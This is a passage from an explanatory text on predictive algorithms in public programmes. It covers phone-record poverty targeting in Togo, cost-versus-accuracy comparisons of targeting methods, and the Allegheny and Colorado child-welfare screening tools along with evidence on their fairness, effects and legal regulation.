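| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
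| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test for every household | No data | 37% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme. The methods in the last two rows would have required a full social register, which Togo didn't have. The 37% is probably too low for a real register, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, and a real register goes out of date.

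In the rural comparison, the phone model could score well partly by predicting a person's prefecture, which was one of the facts in the proxy means test used as its target. The prefectures where people made calls were among the model's most important inputs. The nationwide simulation avoids this problem because its target is measured consumption. In that simulation, the share of the poor missed by the phone model was only 2 percentage points lower than the share missed by choosing cantons, and giving priority to farm workers did slightly better than the model.

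### People the model never scored

All these figures leave out people without phones. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

If half of the 290 poorest people had no phone, the model would find only 47% of the other 145, or 68 people, and the exclusion error would be 77% instead of 53%. The actual exclusion error was probably lower, because people could register with their own SIM card on someone else's phone, and 77% of rural households had a phone.

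Many others dropped out before their scores mattered, so a more accurate model would not have helped them. About 40% of voters in the chosen cantons tried to register, and 72% of those subscribers who did eventually succeeded, after four tries on average. This implies that only about 29% of voters registered. Of the SIM cards people registered in the first two months, 27% had no recent calls or texts to calculate a score from.

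Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and found no large errors for particular ethnic groups. But they tested only heads of households with active phones, so they couldn't detect the exclusion of women without active phones.

### Why this task suited prediction

The model estimated what people were consuming at the time, so it didn't have to predict a lost job or a death in the family. Its errors came from missing information and rough measurements, which better data could reduce. It also largely avoided selective labels, because the training data came from a survey of phone users rather than from records of whom officials had helped before. Only 35% of the people called completed the survey, so some selection remained, though the researchers gave more weight to groups that seldom responded.

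A wrong flag in Amsterdam could lead to a visit from an investigator, whereas in Togo it led to a small payment. The harm fell on poor people who missed out, as it would under any method that couldn't pay everyone. The government also didn't have to predict whether a family needed food or medicine, because the family could decide how to spend the cash.

The alternatives were also crude. Liu and colleagues stress that a predictive system should be compared with what the institution would otherwise do. Togo's other options were to choose people by occupation or pay whole districts, and the original occupation rule did worse than a lottery.

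### Old data, gaming and sudden hardship

Distribution shift could quickly erase most of the model's advantage. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the phone model had gained over choosing recipients by area. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been in use on the networks in 2019.

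People could easily game a rule that paid whoever spent least on calls. A model with about 1,000 inputs is harder to game. The first applicants also couldn't change the records used to score them, because those records ended in September and registration opened in November. If the government used the same method again, people would have a reason to change how they use their phones, so Goodhart's law could still apply.

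The model's complexity also makes a rejection hard to contest, since an applicant can't tell which calls counted against them. And phone records show where people go and whom they call. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and obtained consent from the people they surveyed, but they scored every subscriber, not only those surveyed.

Phone records also reveal lasting poverty better than sudden hardship. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested similar models in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predictions and survey answers was 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of possessions and 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption, but only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and about zero for income. A taxi driver who lost all his income in the lockdown might still have had the phone records of someone comfortably off. This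 matters less for the rural phase, which was meant to reach the poorest, than it would for a programme designed to replace lost earnings.

A randomized trial of the rural payments assigned 49,083 eligible people to receive money immediately or several months later. Phone interviews with 9,511 of them showed small improvements from the early payments: 0.06 standard deviations in food security, 0.07 in mental health and 0.04 in how people rated their own economic status. Aiken and colleagues did not get similar results when they tried to measure the effects from phone records instead. The trial is good evidence that the cash helped, but it doesn't test whether the model chose the right people, because everyone in it had already passed the model's cut-off.

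### When a less accurate method does more good

A proxy means test finds more of the poor, but visiting every household takes money that could go to aid. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) weighed this cost against accuracy for a GiveDirectly programme in Bangladesh and for the one in Togo. The last three rows of the table show the good each method would do as a share of what free and perfect targeting would achieve.

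| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $5 million | About $5 million |
| Households to assess | 100,000 | 207,000 |
| Cost of assessing one more household by proxy means test | $1.25 | $4.00 |
| Payment per household with a proxy means test | $229 | $78 |
| Payment per household with phone scores | $236 | $82 |
| Benefit with a proxy means test | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Benefit with phone scores | 45.1% | 68.1% |
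| Benefit with a lottery | 32.6% | 34.9% |

Phone scores were much less accurate in Bangladesh, where they identified 32% of the poorest households, compared with 52% for the proxy means test. The programme covered one small region, where households were similar and therefore hard to tell apart. Community meetings, in which neighbours ranked each other's households, identified only 26%. The neighbours also favoured widows and widowers, so some of their apparent errors may reflect a different idea of need.

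Phone scores work better when a programme has little money for each household it must assess. With proxy means tests at $4 per household, this meant a budget below $15 per household assessed in Bangladesh and $51 in Togo. The researchers estimate that phone scores would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

The result for Togo is fragile because phone scores led by only 2.4 percentage points and the analysis left out households whose phone records the researchers couldn't match. The Bangladesh analysis included such households and ranked them last for aid. Simply choosing the poorest cantons achieved 61.8% of the possible benefit.

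### Whether the poorest gain the most

These calculations also assume that a payment raises every recipient's consumption by the amount paid. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether poorer households gain as much as others. In their experiment in rural Kenya, GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages.

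The researchers used data on 4,749 such households to predict how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would add. They compared the half predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most, though a household could belong to both. The deprived half consumed 45% less per person, but the payment's effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half predicted to gain most. Households headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain more, while those headed by the young or the old were more likely to be deprived.

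Which half should get the money depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household. On these averages, paying the deprived half does more good only if a dollar is worth over 1.64 times as much to them. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to consumption, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times as much to them, so paying them does only slightly more good.

Haushofer and colleagues made a more detailed, household-by-household calculation using a different formula for the value of a dollar. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive".

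The comparison of Bangladesh and Togo gives much more weight to the poor, treating a dollar as worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. By that standard, a dollar would be worth about six times as much to Kenya's deprived half, more than enough to outweigh their smaller gains. Whether to give aid to the most deprived people or to those who would benefit most is therefore partly a moral choice that no experiment can settle.

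The Kenyan result may also apply poorly to emergency aid. A family can invest $1,000 in a business, but Togo's payments came to about $70 per person and were meant to cover basic needs. In Kenya, the more deprived households improved more on an index of food security. Haushofer and colleagues discount this finding because the index measures food per person, and the same sum buys more per person in a small family.

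### Better predictions or wider coverage

Suppose an agency does want to reach the worst-off. It can improve its predictions or assess more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, extend Perdomo's earlier comparison of these two investments to this goal. Let *β* be the share of people the agency wants to find and *α* the share it can assess. The value of its predictions is

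*V* = P(*Ŷ* is in the lowest *α* | *Y* is in the lowest *β*),

which is recall under another name.

Suppose the agency wants to find the poorest fifth of the population, can assess a fifth of the population, and has a model with an R-squared of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, it finds about 44% of the poorest fifth. Raising R-squared to 0.45 increases this to about 54%, while assessing two fifths of the population instead increases it to about 69%. Assessing more people is therefore the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

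Better prediction, which the researchers call a "first and last-mile effort", matters most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Between these extremes, expanding capacity usually finds more people than an equal increase in R-squared, though improving prediction can still be the better choice if it costs less.

Records on 274,515 German jobseekers gave similar results. If the employment office assessed a tenth of jobseekers, a model with an R-squared of 0.15 would find 28% of the people who went on to be out of work for over a year, and 56% if the office assessed a quarter. A simple flowchart with four levels of questions did 1% to 8% worse, so an office could make up the difference by assessing a few more people.

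Togo had no measure of individual poverty, so even a weak model could help, and the model was cheap. Aiken and colleagues allow $46,600 for the training survey, which would have paid only about 570 more people. Information costs more where each household needs a visit. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models a cash programme in Ethiopia in which surveying a household costs $13 and a payment is $100, both adjusted for local prices, so about eight surveys cost as much as one payment.

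The German model assumes that assessing the wrong person does no harm, but Togo paid everyone its own model selected, so on a fixed budget more recipients meant smaller payments. Dividing $4 million among all 154,238 people who registered would have given each about $26, while dividing it among 29% of them would have given each about $89. In the 2022 study's simulations, the larger, targeted payments did more good, though they assume that a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much.

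## Using the categories to assess a system, with a child-welfare example

Togo's government had only weeks to find poor families it knew almost nothing about. Most agencies have more time and can assess a predictive system before they rely on it. Researchers have proposed several tools for such assessments.

Wang and colleagues wrote a rubric to accompany their seven objections. The 2023 draft describes 27 questions, two to five for each objection, based on common failures in the systems they studied. Advocates, community organizers and journalists can use them to challenge a system, and developers can use them to defend one. A system needs a convincing answer to every objection, so an accurate system whose decisions nobody can appeal would still fail.

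*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) covers an earlier stage, when a team is deciding whether to build a model at all. It criticizes checklists of what a team must do before release, because they assume that there will be a release. In its five-part protocol, the team first describes the decision, then asks whether the target captures what matters, whether each input has a plausible connection to the outcome, and whether the people in the training data resemble those the model will score. Finally, the team weighs the answers against other considerations, such as efficiency. The protocol is only an outline, and practitioners would need to help write the detailed questions.

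In one of its prompts, the team imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future and decides what to ask it. A child-welfare agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. The agency knows whether anyone reported a child again, but people report some families more readily than others, and a report can be unfounded. Removal from home is usually a sign of serious concern, but the agency can observe it only for children it has investigated. The team therefore has to choose between repeat reports, a noisy target recorded for every child, and removal, a firmer target with selective labels.

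Liu and colleagues propose evaluating decisions and outcomes instead of predictions. An agency would ask whether the score changes what staff do, and whether that change helps anyone. In one pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers received software that suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so even perfect ones would have made little difference.

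The strongest evidence for this approach comes from randomly choosing the cases in which staff see a score. An agency that can't do that can compare people on either side of a cut-off, as researchers did in Wisconsin, or compare outcomes before and after the launch. An agency also needs to interview staff, because it may not be able to tell from the numbers alone why a tool failed. Outsiders can rarely do any of this without the agency's records.

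### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare. When someone phones to report a concern about a child, the tool uses hundreds of items in county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score and the caller's account, then decides whether to open an investigation. Screeners have this choice only for reports of a risk of harm, and they must send reports of physical or sexual abuse for investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

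Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence for six of their seven objections to the tool and partial evidence for the other, which concerns limits to prediction. Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest.

Checking for target-construct mismatch means asking whether the tool predicts harm to children, which is what the county cares about. On their project website, Wang and colleagues give the target as placement in foster care or multiple referrals within two years. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists target outcomes among the major changes in the second version, which the county introduced in December 2018. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the target as a judge ordering a child's removal from home within two years. But on its web page, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing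 harm", which is the construct.

A removal order reflects what officials and judges believed about a family, and they can be wrong or biased. The developers' best reply is a study, cited by Coston and colleagues, in which children with higher removal scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. Hospital records don't depend on child-welfare workers' decisions, so this is good evidence that the target is related to harm. It doesn't rule out the problem with the care-management software, because children in equal danger could still get different scores. There is still a mismatch between removal and harm, but it is smaller than it would be for repeat referrals alone.

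Wang and colleagues use the category of distribution shift to ask which people the data cover. A parent who gets mental health treatment through a public programme leaves a record in the county's data, but a parent who pays a private therapist doesn't. The tool may therefore give a poor family a higher score than a richer family with the same problems.

This is a serious objection, but most of it isn't distribution shift. The families in the training data and the families the tool scores both come from calls to the county, and their records have the same gaps. Retraining on newer data would leave those gaps in place. The county could find out how much they matter by comparing injuries among children with the same score whose families use public services to different extents. Real distribution shift comes from selective labels, because the county observes removals mainly among families it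 has investigated but scores many families it hasn't.

### How accurate the scores are, and for whom

When the tool launched, its developers reported 77% accuracy for predicting placement in care and compared the tool's accuracy to a mammogram's. They later found that data leakage had made their original estimates too optimistic. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites an internal county report from 2019 in which the tool had an AUC of 0.72. The paper studied a similar tool in Colorado, which had an AUC of 0.76.

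Both tools do better than guessing, but a high score can sound more alarming than it is. In Colorado, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a predicted 14% chance of removal within two years, and the top score of 20 meant only 48%. Workers could see these percentages on the screen but seem to have discussed only the scores. The limits to prediction are a good reason not to let a score decide a case, but the scores may still help workers choose which family histories to read more carefully.

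The evidence on disparate performance seems contradictory. Wang and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that decisions based on the Allegheny scores alone would produce a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigates Black and white children. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures, summarizes an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union that also found higher investigation rates for Black families, as well as higher scores for households with disabled residents. But Grimon and Mills cite two evaluations, one written with help from people who built the tool, in which racial disparities fell after the county introduced it.

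Both findings can be right, because screeners don't always follow the scores. Suppose that without the tool, screeners investigate 50% of reported Black children and 35% of reported white children, a gap of 15 points. Following the scores alone would produce a gap of 20 points. But if screeners drop some weak cases against Black families because of low scores, and overrule some high scores for other Black families, the final gap could be 10 points. So the research on scores is a strong argument against automating the decision, but it is only weak evidence that the county was fairer without the tool.

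A smaller gap isn't always an improvement either. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) asks whether the duty to avoid reinforcing racial disparities will make such tools less effective. If children in one group are in more danger, equal investigation rates would leave some of them without help. The county would need a measure of harm from outside the child-welfare system to find out whether the danger differs between groups.

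### Errors that families cannot see

The tool fails most clearly on contestability. Families can't dispute scores they don't know about. Wang and colleagues describe a glitch that gave some Allegheny families the wrong scores. The families couldn't ask for a correction because they didn't know about the error. In Colorado, parents whose cases the county didn't investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Workers there knew the tool's inputs but weren't told why a particular score was high, so they couldn't have explained it to a parent.

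An agency has some reason for secrecy, since warning a violent parent about a visit could put a child at risk. That reason doesn't apply after the investigation is over. An agency could then show parents the records behind the score and correct any mistakes before the next call.

The evidence on Goodhart's law is weaker. Wang and colleagues cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who found that parents who feel watched may withdraw from the community networks that could support them. A hostile neighbour or relative can also phone in false reports, which raise a family's score. Both problems are plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how often they happen or how much they reduce the tool's accuracy. Withdrawal would be worse than ordinary gaming, because a parent who avoids treatment to keep it off the record may put the child in more danger.

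Staff can also manipulate such systems. Liu and colleagues cite interview evidence that child-welfare caseworkers changed an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted. This is harder in Allegheny, where the tool takes its data directly from county records.

### Whether the score improves decisions

The prediction-intervention gap raises the most important question, whether children are safer when screeners see a score. One reason for doubt is that a high score may lead to an investigation, which can lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, so the score may help cause the removal it predicts. The county reduces this risk by not showing the score to investigators, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, but the investigation can still reveal things that lead to a removal.

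Second, the tool doesn't distinguish between a child at risk because of poverty and one at risk because of abuse. The first family may need money or housing more than an investigation. If the county's past help worked, families who benefit from help could also look safe in the records, just as asthma patients looked safe in the pneumonia model's data because they had received intensive care.

Grimon and Mills tested the Colorado tool in a randomized trial between November 2020 and March 2022. The same research centre had developed both tools, and both predicted removal within two years. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and chose which families to investigate. The researchers randomly selected which families' scores the teams could see. They used hospital records to follow 4,681 children.

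| Outcome | Without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (13% fewer) | 0.112 |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

A p-value of 0.068 means that if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The evidence for fewer injuries is encouraging but not conclusive. The index gives slightly stronger evidence, but the researchers had specified only its six parts in advance, not how they would combine them. Other combinations also favoured the tool, with p-values up to 0.10. The trial found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

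The workers seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often. The tool did not use the new allegation, and most of its predictive power came from a family's past contact with child-welfare services. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of this history left workers more time to think about what had changed. Judging from the teams' notes, the tool appears to have drawn attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances.

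If this explanation is right, the benefit may have little to do with prediction. A one-line summary such as "six reports and two investigations since 2015" might have worked as well as the score. The trial had no group of families whose workers saw such a summary without a score, so its results can't show whether the score helped more than a summary would have.

The trial also found that when teams could not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, the rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An earlier version of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant reduction in differences in harm between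 social groups. That result came from a software error, and the corrected estimates are not statistically significant.

A separate study, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but they didn't object to algorithms on principle.

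How often workers override a score is weak evidence of whether it helps them. The Colorado teams did not follow the scores mechanically either, and children there seem to have done better. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who could see the scores made better decisions than the scores alone would have produced. Liu and colleagues recommend different designs depending on whether staff have information the model lacks. When staff have such information and must make the final decision, the design should aim to show them when their own judgment is likely to be better, instead of persuading them to comply.

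### The county's defence

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that the tool supports professional judgment without replacing it, and that it summarizes data that would take staff a long time to review by hand. The county held a public competition to choose the developers, consulted residents, and published outside evaluations. In an ethical review that the county published, the reviewers judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Few of the systems in the other cases had as much documentation.

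The county's main evaluation is weaker evidence than the Colorado trial. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Both measures depend on what officials and callers do, so a decision not to investigate would count as accurate even if the child suffered during those two months and nobody noticed.

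The Colorado results don't settle whether the Allegheny tool works. The Colorado county was 92% white and richer than average, and its workers decided in teams. The scores seem to have improved fairness more in larger teams, so a single screener taking calls might use them differently. Allegheny County could test the tool in its own trial with hospital records.

In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use. Oregon abandoned a similar tool in 2022 after criticism of the Allegheny one. StateScoop reports that only a few state and local agencies have adopted such models, and that the federal government is encouraging more to do so.

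### Who should have to prove what

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. At present, advocates have to show that each new system is harmful, often without access to the model or its data. Wang and colleagues see decisions about people's lives as a form of power, which always needs justification. They would demand stronger justification from governments than from private firms, and also when people can't go elsewhere or when a decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A child-protection agency would therefore have to justify its system far more thoroughly than a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

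The main objection is that human judgment isn't held to the same standard. No one required the Colorado teams to justify their decisions before they had the tool, even though the trial suggests that they were investigating low-risk Black families far too often. If an agency has to prove that a model is harmless but can keep its current practice without any proof, it may reject a model that would be an improvement. This is a real danger because research has found that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts from the same information.

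There are still reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a human screener. One screener's mistakes affect only that screener's cases, while a model's mistakes can affect every family in every county that buys it. People may also trust a model's score more than they should. The strongest reason is practical, since developers and agencies have the data and can produce the evidence much more easily than critics can, as the reporters who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model discovered.

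The fairest rule would require the developer to provide the evidence, but the system would be judged against current practice rather than perfection. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they say a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. An agency would then have to evaluate its current decisions too, which few do.

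An agency can follow this rule by starting with a limited trial, even though it can't know whether a tool improves outcomes until staff use it. The agency can first run the tool without showing staff the scores, as hospitals can with a sepsis alert, and then show the scores in randomly chosen cases. Allegheny County commissioned its evaluations before the launch, but it published the impact evaluation in April 2019, more than two and a half years after the tool went into use.

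### Alternatives to individual predictions

Some of the seven problems disappear if an agency makes the decision another way. Wang and colleagues favour priority categories in some cases and use the first Covid-19 vaccines in the United States as an example. Officials put people into groups, such as health workers and older people, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. Age is a good predictor of risk, so the groups used some of the same information as a ranking would have. But the public could debate whether health workers deserved priority for the dangers they had faced, and people could work out roughly when their turn would come. However, well-organized groups can lobby for a better place in the queue.

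A simple point score keeps the prediction but makes it easier to check. The credit-scoring company FICO chose simpler regression models after finding that complex ones were only slightly more accurate. The loss of accuracy can be larger, as in a study of police misconduct cited by Liu and colleagues, where a very simple model had 25% to 30% lower recall than machine learning for the riskiest 5% of officers. A child-welfare score could give points for past reports and investigations, since much of the Colorado tool's accuracy came from past contact. Parents could calculate it themselves and spot a report that belonged to another family. But the score would still count malicious reports and have more data on families who had already attracted officials' attention.

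In a partial lottery, an agency sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. This suits research grants or college places, where nobody can reliably distinguish between many good applicants. Wang and colleagues doubt that it suits decisions such as bail, where people in the same position should get the same treatment. A child-welfare agency would also be wrong to ignore a clear sign of abuse because of a random draw.

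A lottery for borderline cases is easier to defend, and it would provide information that no risk score can. Suppose a county receives 100 reports and can investigate 30. Workers agree that 20 are urgent and 40 need no action, which leaves 40 uncertain cases and 10 investigations. If the county picks those 10 cases at random, it can later compare injuries among the children in them with injuries among the children in the other 30. Over many draws, it would learn how much an investigation helps in uncertain cases.

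The last alternative is to make the resource less scarce. This is clearly good for tutoring, but less clearly for child-welfare investigations, which can be intrusive and traumatic. About 37% of American children are the subject of one before adulthood, according to research that Grimon and Mills cite. Hiring more investigators would burden more families as well as protect more children. Offering families money, childcare or treatment without an investigation avoids that problem and makes a wrong prediction much less harmful. But it costs more than a model, which may be why agencies turn to models first.

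### What the law requires

Existing law usually applies to a decision whether or not a computer helped to make it. American employment law, for example, has a four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats it as a warning sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a hiring tool passes 50% of men, a pass rate below 40% for women would be a warning sign. Liu and colleagues point out that this is only the first step in a longer legal process. They also note that medicine and finance are much more regulated than criminal justice and education.

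Some governments have added rules specifically for algorithms. Since 2019, for example, Canada has required government agencies to assess an algorithm's impact on society, as Coston and colleagues describe.

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban also does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime.

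The Act permits many other systems but treats them as high-risk, including ones that screen job applicants, assess students, score creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using one. Most of these duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

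These duties cover much of the rubric and the validity protocol, including data quality, accuracy and oversight. They don't require a developer to show that decisions made with the system leave people better off, so a dropout warning system could comply with all of them without helping any students graduate.
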